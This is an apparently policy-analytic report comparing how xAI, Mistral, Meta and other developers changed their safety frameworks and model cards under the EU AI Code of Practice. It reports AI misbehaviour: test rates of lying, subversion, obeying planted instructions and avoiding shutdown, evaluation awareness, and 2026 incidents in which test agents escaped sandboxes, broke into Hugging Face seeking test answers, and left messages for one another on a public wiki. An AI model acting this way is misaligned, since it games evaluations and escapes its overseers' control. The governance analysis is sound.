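xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, came out as California's SB 53 was about to take effect. xAI stated that it complied with that law and replaced its own definition of catastrophe, which began at more than 100 deaths, with the law's lower figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It kept both numerical thresholds and added monitoring for critical incidents and a review of risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal use. It also made risk owners responsible for periodic audits. Under the Code's recommended arrangement, the people who own a risk would not also be the ones who assure the board that the company manages it well. Manipulation was still missing, and so was any reference to the Code.

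xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, cites the Code's safety chapter in footnotes and adopts all four of its specified risks. Its account of risk analysis follows the steps of the Code's Commitment 3 in order, from gathering outside information to monitoring after release. xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and to maintain a "Security Goal" that covers insiders and even state-sponsored attackers.

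But xAI removed both numerical thresholds. It writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but publishes none of them. It also dropped the list of critical biological steps, the passages on third-party review, and the promise that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously without retaliation. The Code does not explain why xAI removed the thresholds, since it requires measurable tiers, and SB 53 also requires large developers to define thresholds. xAI may have moved its numbers to the version for the AI Office. The policy now resembles the Code more closely but is harder for outsiders to check.

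### Model cards after August 2025

xAI's record on publishing cards improved after Grok 4. It reported testing before release in both xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, among other subjects.

xAI partly relapsed with Grok 4.20. Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) shows that the testing company could run a beta version through xAI's API by 13 March 2026, but the system card is dated 7 April. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is nevertheless more thorough than the Grok 4 card, though some of its results are worse.

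| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Subversive actions against xAI in staged scenarios | 12% | 4% |
| Cooperation with misuse when the operator's instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |
| Carrying out harmful multi-step tasks (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Obeying instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |

For the last two tests, xAI published only Grok 4.20's results, so a reader has to look up Grok 4's in the older card. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of the change, since Grok 4's main protection was a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. xAI had set no limit for either test, so the worse results could not breach its framework.

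xAI broadened its outside testing. In 2025 it had cited third-party tests of cyber abilities. For Grok 4.20, it also gave outside evaluators an early version to test its refusals and audit it for deception and scheming. This is closer to what the Code requires, but xAI did not name the evaluators, so nobody else can judge their independence or qualifications.

The same card has a heading for harmful manipulation, the Code's own term, though xAI didn't add the risk to its framework until nearly three months later. The test under that heading is a game in which Grok tries to get another AI model to say a codeword that Grok can't use. xAI had already used the game for Grok 4. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games, against 13 per cent for Grok 4, and xAI inferred that Grok 4.20's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. The low score is some evidence that the model is weak at persuasion,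 but its opponent was a small model, Grok 3 Mini, so the game didn't test whether it could manipulate a person who had come to trust it over several weeks.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), first published on 12 August, contains no manipulation test at all, although xAI had made manipulation one of its four main risks six weeks earlier. It also lacks the sabotage scenarios of the Grok 4.20 card. Its section on behaviour covers only honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Elsewhere xAI describes how an early Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up its own chat system and produced three changes that xAI now uses. It presents this as a useful ability, although the Code counts models that improve AI models among the concerns under loss of control.

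The card is stronger on cyber offence and biology. xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model to test its cyber abilities. In xAI's own tests with safeguards, Grok 4.6 refused all dangerous biological and chemical requests. Without safeguards, it scored 67 per cent on a virology test on which expert virologists average 22 per cent. xAI says its results are below the "safety thresholds" in its framework, but the June framework does not state any.

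Microsoft, which sells access to Grok, ran its own tests and reports on its *Grok 4* page that the model was less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft's *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* page also ranks that newer model as less safe than its alternatives. Grok and its competitors may both have improved, but Grok had not caught up. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", partly because of poor age checks and content moderation. Those are mostly consumer-protection problems outside the Code's four risks, and the European case about images made with Grok falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

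### Which pressure had the most effect

The Seoul commitment best explains why xAI had a framework. Much of the August text, including the two risk categories, came from the February draft. The commitment does not explain why xAI finished the document that August, three months after its own deadline. Public criticism is a good explanation for the Grok 4 card, because the lack of one had become a news story and the Code would not have required a full public card.

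The Code probably influenced when xAI published the two documents, which came out about three weeks after it announced its signature. xAI wrote in the card that it was reporting on versions of Grok 4 available to customers "including in the EU", and the framework's new phrase "risk acceptance criteria" resembles the Code's wording. But the Code seems to have had little influence on the documents' contents, because xAI overlooked manipulation, which a company working through the safety chapter would be unlikely to do.

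According to xAI, the December revision was mostly a response to SB 53. The June 2026 revision was just as clearly a response to the Code, but xAI made it eleven months after announcing its signature and about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The prospect of fines may therefore have influenced xAI more than signing the Code did.

Evidence that xAI changed its conduct is weaker. The Code is a plausible reason for the wider outside testing in April 2026, since SB 53 only requires developers to describe the role of outsiders. The Code is also consistent with the manipulation heading in that month's card, but xAI published no manipulation test for Grok 4.6. If xAI offers that model in the EU, its Model Report has to cover manipulation. Either the AI Office has results that the public hasn't seen, or xAI released its most capable model without a test that its own framework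 calls for.

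## Mistral and other signatories with thin or no safety policies

If the Code helps developers with weak safety practices more than those with strong ones, its effect should be easiest to see in signatories that had no safety policy when they signed. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, had a draft policy, but Mistral, a French developer best known for its open-weight models, had not published one. In May 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments listed Mistral among the companies that had promised a framework on severe risks by February 2025. In December 2025, five months after the Code came out, Mistral was still missing from METR's list of published policies.

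### What Mistral had disclosed by July 2025

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* examines Medium 3, a model from May 2025. Mistral scored one point on the twelve indicators that run from the risks a developer considers to the thresholds it sets. It earned that point for describing how it protects model weights from theft. It had not published a list of the risks it considered while developing the model, the results of risk tests, the names of outside evaluators or the level of risk at which it would hold a model back. These scores measure disclosure, so Mistral may have run tests without publishing the results.

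Mistral's published safety work dealt with harmful content rather than catastrophes. The company offered customers a moderation service and had promised to stress-test its models for child sexual abuse material throughout development. But in May 2025, Kroet reported that Mistral's Pixtral-Large model had given a tester advice on luring a minor. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the findings in detail.

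MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* is more favorable. With a filter on its answers, the model earned "Very Good", the second-highest grade, on a French-language benchmark whose hazards include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the benchmark grades answers and doesn't measure what a model could do for someone who removed the filter.

### Which Mistral models have systemic risk

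Mistral may not have needed a Framework in its first year as a signatory, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its public register lists Large 3, released on 2 December 2025, simply as a "General Purpose AI Model", and gives the same label to Medium 3 and its successors of August 2025 and April 2026. Mistral assigns these labels itself, and Stanford CRFM found no figure for Medium 3's training computation that would let outsiders check them.

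*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists the older Mistral Large 2, alongside GPT-4o and Grok 4, as a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Its successor, Large 3, can be larger and still fall below the threshold because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed for training. Mistral could also have submitted evidence that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the Act allows. Large 2 has until August 2027 to comply.

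If the labels are right, the safety chapter did not apply to any new model Mistral released between July 2025 and the autumn of 2026, so the lack of a public framework in that period is not evidence that Mistral ignored the Code. Mistral had still missed its Seoul deadline, which did not depend on the EU's threshold.

The European Open Source AI Index found the weights for Mistral Large 3, but no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or information on its training data. Mistral's register offers a documentation file for the model, but this is weak evidence of the safety chapter's influence because the Act's general duties include technical documentation. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks content against policies a developer writes in plain language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation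 for AI models* (2026). It is a tool for customers and does not commit Mistral to anything.

### Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, calling it its largest and most capable model. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Large 4 would cross 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens.

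The hardware also allows an estimate of training compute. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, which is optimistic, training would pass the threshold in about 30 days. At a third of that speed, it would take about three months. Mistral's description of the training does not include the length of the run, but either period would be normal for a flagship model. Large 4 therefore probably counts as a model with systemic risk. If so, it is the first new Mistral model to need a full assessment and a Model Report.

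At the faster rate, the same chips would need ten months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for California's SB 53. Large 4 probably falls below that threshold, so Mistral is one of the few developers whose new safety practices would be hard to attribute to that law.

Mistral released Large 4's weights on 29 October, about three weeks after the preview, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were to test a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber abilities. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. The delay made sense for an open model, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Letting testers use a less restricted version also fits the Code's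 rules on evaluators' access.

The Code is only one possible reason for this. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview that spring without citing the Code, and Mistral had a commercial motive to involve security companies, since it markets Large 4 to defenders who find closed models too quick to refuse. The timing also casts some doubt on the Code's role. The Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market, and a public preview probably counts as putting it on the market. Tests run in October would have come too late unless Mistral had already done a full assessment, which it may have.

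The model also changed while outsiders were testing it. Three more weeks of training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28 to 41 per cent. Testers who saw only the preview therefore examined a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

When Mistral released the weights, it reported that the model refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests across three public test sets, up from 95 per cent for the preview. This figure describes the model as released, and someone who downloads the weights can retrain it to refuse less. Mistral also reports that the preview scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, at reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Attackers need to reproduce vulnerabilities as much as defenders do. A cyber risk tier stating the score at which Mistral would not release the weights would be more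 informative than a refusal rate. The Model Report would also have to cover the other three specified risks.

There is no evidence that Mistral has published a Safety and Security Framework or a summary of a Model Report for Large 4. The AI Office may have both.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere

Amazon and Microsoft already had safety policies when they signed the Code. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early list by METR, includes both. The table shows how many of its nine elements METR counted in December 2025 for each of five signatories that had promised a framework at Seoul.

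| Signatory | Policy METR listed in December 2025 | Elements, of 9 | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 9 | CBRN, cyber offence, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 8 | CBRN, cyber offence, automated AI research |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 4 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code |
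| IBM | None | – | – |
| Mistral | None | – | – |

Amazon's and Microsoft's policies cover the same risks METR recorded in March, before the Code. Google had added manipulation to its published policy by then, but they had not. There is no public evidence that either company had revised its policy because of the Code by the end of 2025, though each may have given the AI Office a separate document.

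Microsoft's policy sorts each dangerous ability into low, medium, high or critical risk, so the company could easily name a tier its models have not reached, as the Code requires. But the Code also requires measurable tiers, and Microsoft calls its thresholds qualitative, defending them as more flexible while the science is young. Amazon sets "critical capability thresholds" that trigger safeguards when a model crosses them. If either company added a manipulation threshold, the Code would be a likely reason. Numerical tiers would be weaker evidence of the Code's influence, since SB 53 also calls for thresholds.

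By METR's count, Cohere's policy had gained one element since March, but it still dealt mostly with everyday business risks. Cohere's policy and IBM's lack of one are both compatible with the Code if neither company's models pose systemic risk.

### A signatory's model below the threshold

Little of the Code applies to most models. Ministral 3 3B, a Mistral model with about 3 billion parameters, is an example. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. At exactly 10 trillion, the same rule of thumb gives 1.8 × 10^23 operations. According to CSET, the Act treats a model as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, so Ministral is just above that threshold. It would need about 55 times as much computation to reach 10^25. Mistral built it from an earlier model, Small 3.1, whose training may also count, but that is unlikely to close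 the gap.

Mistral therefore doesn't have to write a Framework or Model Report, define risk tiers, or use external evaluators for Ministral. It does need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Prović explains that even the transparency chapter exempts models released under a free and open licence, unless they have systemic risk.

Mistral now publishes a summary of its training data, which is a real change. Stanford CRFM quotes its earlier position as "We do not communicate on our training datasets." AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, an outside assessment, gives the summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, partly because it doesn't list the websites Mistral crawled. Article 53 of the AI Act explains the change better than the Code does, since it binds companies that never signed the Code. The summary also has nothing to do with severe risks.

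Many of the other signatories are probably in the same position for all their models. They still had reasons to sign. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that EU officials promised simpler compliance and greater legal certainty to companies that followed the Code. Prović estimated in July 2025 that the threshold captured about 33 models, and saw a discrepancy with the 5 to 15 providers the drafters had in mind. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models.

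### Does a common minimum raise the weakest firms?

The case for the Code starts from the wide differences between companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A developer with a typical policy could therefore improve greatly by adopting existing practices. Campos stresses that the Code requires developers to address its four main risks, so a newcomer can't comply with a policy that covers only malware.

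The Code's safety chapter could change practices only at companies with models it covers. A developer's safety policy can be thin because the developer neglects safety or because its models are far from the frontier. Most signatories with the thinnest policies in July 2025 had no covered models, so the chapter was not going to change their practices. Mistral could be an exception if Large 4 is above the threshold for coverage.

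Sceptics also doubt that a small company could carry out its written safety policy. Such policies have become easy to write, since METR (2025) offers its model framework as an editable document, with a French version. A later edition from METR (2025) has a heading for the "allocation of appropriate resources", but completing that section is much easier than hiring people who can test for biological risks. The Code also expects an executive to monitor risk without running research or products, which is difficult for a start-up with forty employees.

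So far this objection is a prediction. The nearest example is xAI, which named manipulation in its framework and then published a model card without a test for it, but xAI is not a small company. Mistral isn't a typical small firm either, since it has its own data centres and thousands of advanced chips. However, the threshold is getting cheaper to reach. On the optimistic assumption above, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at $4 per chip-hour. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, companies with few safety staff could soon be training covered models.

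The Code's requirements are flexible. Samwald and colleagues expect state-of-the-art methods but accept a less advanced one if it can conclusively rule out a risk, so developers of modest models can avoid the most expensive tests. The chapter also lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simplified ways, and the European Commission has proposed extending some of the Act's simplified arrangements, such as shorter technical documentation, to somewhat larger firms.

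Shorter paperwork doesn't necessarily weaken safety, and it could give a small team time to run more tests. Exempting a small company from reporting is riskier, because the report to the AI Office may be the only time anyone outside a little-known company checks its reasoning. Large developers publish system cards and attract journalists and watchdogs.

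## Meta, which refused to sign

Meta did not sign any chapter of the Code but has the same duties under the AI Act as the signatories. Its policies and reports since July 2025 therefore help show which of the signatories' changes a company might have made without signing.

### The refusal of 18 July 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn eight days after the Commission published the Code, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two main reasons, that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, he also thought it could slow AI progress in Europe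 and affect European companies. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that Meta had criticized the Commission's work on general-purpose models before.

Kaplan did not name a chapter or a measure. His second reason has some basis in the safety chapter, since Article 55 of the Act mentions neither independent external evaluators nor deadlines in days. But Article 55 is so general that any code would have to add detail, and a company that dislikes the added detail can prove its compliance another way.

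Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. It has since joined a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, a few days after Google, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. Meta presented this as a continuation of labelling work it had begun in February 2024, and warned against confusing users with too many labels. Like the General-Purpose AI Code, the labelling code is voluntary and rests on duties that bind companies whether or not they sign. Meta therefore doesn't object to EU codes in general, and the one it signed was close to what it was already doing.

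### From "stop" to "with mitigations"

The baseline for Meta is version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, whose date is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute dates it to 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates it to 3 February 2025, and Meta's own change log has no entry between that day and April 2026. Meta (2025) calls the document its first iteration, so it is probably safe to treat it as Meta's policy before the Code.

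That policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model reached the "critical" threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta would then stop development until it found adequate protections. A model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario was "high" risk, and Meta would not release it until protections had reduced the risk to moderate.

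Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Meta published it the next day, when it launched Muse Spark, its new model. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in that scenario. Meta also changed its rule that a harm must be new. Meta used to ask whether someone could already cause the harm with existing tools, and now asks whether they could do so without general-purpose AI.

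If a Meta model and two competitors' models could each guide a small group through making a pathogen, Meta could argue under version 1.1 that its model enabled nothing unique and that the harm was not new. Both arguments are weaker under version 2. Google and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, moved in the opposite direction and now let themselves take competitors' models into account. The Code requires a company to find the risks from its own model acceptable, so on this point Meta moved closer to the Code and the two signatories moved away from it.

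Meta also softened the consequences. "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it looks, because the old text also let Meta continue once its protections were good enough. In September 2025 Google had dropped a sentence about pausing, and in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Since both signatories and a non-signatory weakened their commitments in similar ways within seven months, competition is a more likely cause than anything in the Code.

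### Which of the signatories' changes Meta also made

| Element | Leading signatories | Meta, April to July 2026 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI added it | No such risk domain | The Code |
| Loss of control | New or broader tiers | New risk domain | SB 53 or a general trend |
| External evaluation | Some outside tests, cautious promises | Some outside tests, cautious promises | No visible effect of the Code |
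| Reports on models | Model Reports to the AI Office, public system cards | Long public reports | SB 53 for the public reports |
| Numerical limits | Few; xAI removed its two | Several | Meta's own choice |

The clearest difference is over manipulation. Meta considers only risks that meet four criteria, including that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. A campaign that gradually changes what voters believe would probably fail this test. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually and leaves them to its "other safety and integrity processes". OpenAI used very similar criteria when it dropped persuasion in April 2025, but it had to put manipulation back on its list after signing the Code, whereas Meta could keep applying its own definition.

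The closest risk to manipulation in Meta's framework is large-scale fraud, including the automated grooming of victims, which Meta treats as a cyber risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also describes tests for social engineering, sycophancy and deception. These are relevant to manipulation, but Meta does not use them to decide whether a model could sway large populations or senior officials. Meta kept the same three risk domains in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of the model that reasons for longer.

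The AI Act alone could have led Meta to add manipulation to its policy. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named manipulation among the risks that all providers of the most advanced models must address. By then Meta had published two versions of its policy without it. The Code's explicit list of four risks seems to have influenced published policies more than the general wording of Article 55.

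**Loss of control** was absent from version 1.1, but version 2 adds two outcomes to prevent: Meta losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and Meta being unable to monitor it in operation. Meta first checks for warning signs, such as whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it finds any, it runs harder and more realistic tests. Meta made these additions without signing the Code, so signatories that expanded their own tiers in the same months might have done so without the Code too.

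For models with such abilities, Meta gives examples of numerical limits, which most signatories do not publish. A model should be honest in at least 40 per cent of cases on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also used, and should take harmful actions in at most 50 per cent of cases on a test of "agentic misalignment", in which models may act to avoid being switched off. Muse Spark scored 89 per cent for honesty and took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of cases on the misalignment test, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took none. Meta published the 50 per cent limit on the day it launched Muse Spark, so it had probably seen that the model passed narrowly. The limit is measurable, as the Code requires of risk tiers, but not demanding. Three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions in 1.1 per cent of cases.

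On **external evaluation**, Meta promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate", which is as cautious as what OpenAI and Google promise. It had Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examine Muse Spark. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. A separate external team found a handful of working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch.

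Meta thus named an outside evaluator and published an unflattering result, whereas xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, did not name its evaluators. Meta's outside testing still fell short of what the Code requires, because Apollo's tests covered alignment and not all four specified risks. Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of tests developed by academics and the company Scale AI, but its own staff ran them rather than an outside evaluator, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

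Meta now promises a public preparedness report for each frontier release. In the Muse Spark report, which runs to more than 150 pages, Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards would substantially help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, so it rated the unprotected model "high" risk. With safeguards, the deployed system refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests on one biological test, for which Meta's example of an acceptable score is 80 per cent. In July, Meta also could not rule out a "high" rating for Muse Spark 1.1 on cyber offence. The model solved 93 per cent of the tasks in a standard hacking test on the first attempt, up from 65 per cent for its predecessor.

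These reports resemble the Code's Model Reports but follow different rules. Meta will update them when circumstances materially change its assessment, not every six months. It announced the Muse Spark report when it launched the model on 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April, 14 working days later. A signatory could take almost as long to submit its full Model Report, but only if it gave the AI Office an interim version by the release date. Meta also postponed a full assessment of the risk of experts developing new biological weapons, because at first it offered the model only in its own products. A signatory would have had to convince the AI Office that this part of the assessment could wait.

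SB 53 explains most of the new reporting. It requires public reports at release, and Meta's framework closely matches it in the threshold of 10^26 operations, summaries of internal-use risks for the authorities, reasons for redactions, and regular updates for employees who report a problem.

### The Code's wording in Meta's policy

In version 2 of its framework, Meta promises to reassess the framework at least every twelve months, and whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined". This is the Code's wording, which Google had also adopted. In the Muse Spark report, Meta describes protecting model weights against "systemic risks" through every stage up to "post-market monitoring". Both terms come from EU law.

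Meta had good reason to read the Code closely, since a company that doesn't sign may have to compare its own measures with the Code's. The wording may also have come through METR's model framework, which has a heading for "internal-use risk reports", a term Meta also uses. Either way, the Code influenced Meta's policy.

This makes Meta a less useful comparison. The differences between Meta and the signatories may understate the Code's effect, because a change they share could still have come from the Code. The yearly reassessment probably came from the Code, at least in its wording, but Meta's public reports probably did not, because SB 53 required them.

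### What one company can show

Even the contrast on manipulation is only weak evidence that the Code had an effect. If one of the five developers had left manipulation out for reasons unrelated to the Code, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was Meta, the only one that hadn't signed. Adding Amazon and Microsoft, which did sign, does not strengthen the contrast, because neither had added manipulation to its published policies by December 2025.

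Meta also made many other changes at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that it spent nine months rebuilding its AI technology from the ground up before launching Muse Spark. New managers and safety staff may have rewritten the policy as part of that effort. Meta's own explanation, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), is that protections must keep pace as its models become more capable. Muse Spark's biological test results make this plausible, since a company has more need for a policy on dangerous models once it has built one.

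Meta may also have sent the AI Office an unpublished assessment of manipulation. The Commission can now demand one, but outsiders might not learn of it.

### The argument from revealed burden

Meta's refusal also suggests that the Code requires more than companies were already doing. If the Code merely restated existing practice, signing would bring easier supervision with almost no added burden, so every company should sign. Since Meta refused, it must have expected the burdens of signing to outweigh the benefits.

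The weakness of this argument is that Meta had to comply with the same law whether or not it signed the Code. Its refusal can therefore show only that it expected signing to be worse for it overall than complying another way.

Suppose following the Code would cost a company €12 million a year, proving compliance another way would cost €10 million, and the easier supervision that signatories get is worth €3 million. The company should sign, because signing has a net cost of €9 million and refusing costs €10 million. Now suppose a public refusal is worth €2 million because it helps the company in other disputes with the EU. Refusing then has a net cost of €8 million, so the company refuses, even though the Code is no more burdensome than before.

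For the refusal to show that the safety chapter would have changed Meta's practices, several things would have to be true:

- Meta decided on the basis of cost, and not mainly to make a political point.
- The cost came from the safety chapter, and not from the other two.
- Meta expected to do less safety work under the Act alone. If the AI Office demanded the same tests and reports from everyone, the safety work would cost the same either way, and refusing would save only the cost of the commitment itself.
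- Meta's estimate was reasonably accurate, though it made its decision eight days after publication and more than a year before enforcement began.

The third condition is doubtful, because the Commission had warned that refusing to sign would not be an easy way out. *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, notes that officials had already announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Meta might still have preferred not to sign, because a company that describes its own measures keeps some freedom to argue about what Article 55 means on matters such as manipulation, where signatories have accepted the Code's answer.

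If Meta's refusal does show that it expected compliance to be burdensome, then signing would show that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expected to change little. The large developer that the Code would have changed most would then be the one that refused to sign. This inference is open to the same doubts, since the three may also have signed to win goodwill in Brussels or to reassure European customers.

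### Which chapter carries the cost

Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did while calling the copyright terms an overreach. When the final text came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association thought the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but made the copyright terms worse.

Both reactions suggest that copyright was the more burdensome part, at least for companies with large training sets and legal concerns about them. Some of that burden is unavoidable, because the Act itself requires the training summaries and copyright policy that Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) mentions. According to UGGC Avocats, the Code adds more specific commitments to respect rights holders' reservations, reduce the risk that a model produces infringing content, and handle complaints.

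Copyright can therefore explain why Meta rejected the copyright chapter, but not why it rejected the safety chapter. The cost of safety testing is not a convincing reason either, given how much testing Meta has published since. Meta more likely wanted to avoid the commitments it still has not made: assessing manipulation, sending officials nearly unredacted reports, using external evaluators by default, and reporting incidents within a fixed number of days. It promises only to report critical incidents "as appropriate". The four missing commitments are also the parts of the Code with the least precedent in the industry, so if Meta refused to sign because of them, that would support the view that the Code adds most in those areas.

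### Other reasons to refuse

**Open weights.** In July 2025 Meta was best known for its Llama models, which anyone could download. A company can't withdraw such a model or reliably keep safeguards on it, so the Code's duties after release are harder to meet, which may be one reason Meta refused to sign. But Mistral, which also releases its weights, signed. Meta also still didn't sign when it launched Muse Spark, a closed model, though *Life After Llama* describes that launch as a turn away from open weights. It returned to open models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. If Meta had planned this return all along, open weights could still have been part of the reason.

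Authors had sued Meta for copyright infringement over the books it used to train Llama. A company facing such a suit might fear that claimants would cite any new promise about training data against it. However, authors had also sued OpenAI and Anthropic before July 2025, and both companies signed the code. Copyright litigation would also be no reason to refuse the safety chapter.

When Kaplan made his announcement, companies were still trying to change the law itself. The Decoder reports that Mistral and other European firms had recently asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission refused. Meta, one of the largest developers, added to that pressure by refusing to sign, and it made its opposition clearer by rejecting the whole Code than it would have by rejecting one chapter.

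Meta's relations with the Commission have not improved since. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and in April 2026 it rejected Meta's offer to let them in for a fee, according to AFP's *EU rejects Meta's pay-for-access remedy in WhatsApp AI chatbots probe* (2026). It later ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms of access for up to three years, as MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. These events came after the refusal, but they may help explain why Meta has not reconsidered it. They are only a partial explanation, because Meta did join the labelling code.

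AFP notes that the EU's actions against large technology companies have angered President Trump, so Meta could hope for support from Washington if it resisted European rules. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic could have hoped for the same support and still signed the code. The prospect of support may have made it easier for Meta to refuse, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason.

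## The incidents of summer 2026 and the AI Office's first requests

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the Code, and by then they had had about a year to put its security and reporting duties into practice.

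### What happened

The most serious case began on 9 July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous actions, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* (2026). OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, but hundreds of agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the agents were looking for the solution to the test. METR, which investigated the attack independently, thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

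Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. The test environment was meant to be closed, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

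Two earlier cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light only in late August and September. Between 11 May and 2 July, the agents used a German wiki for developers as a message board, leaving results and hints for one another. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that four cybersecurity researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. In May, OpenAI's agents also used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Its operator suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files.

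### The dates beside the deadlines

The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
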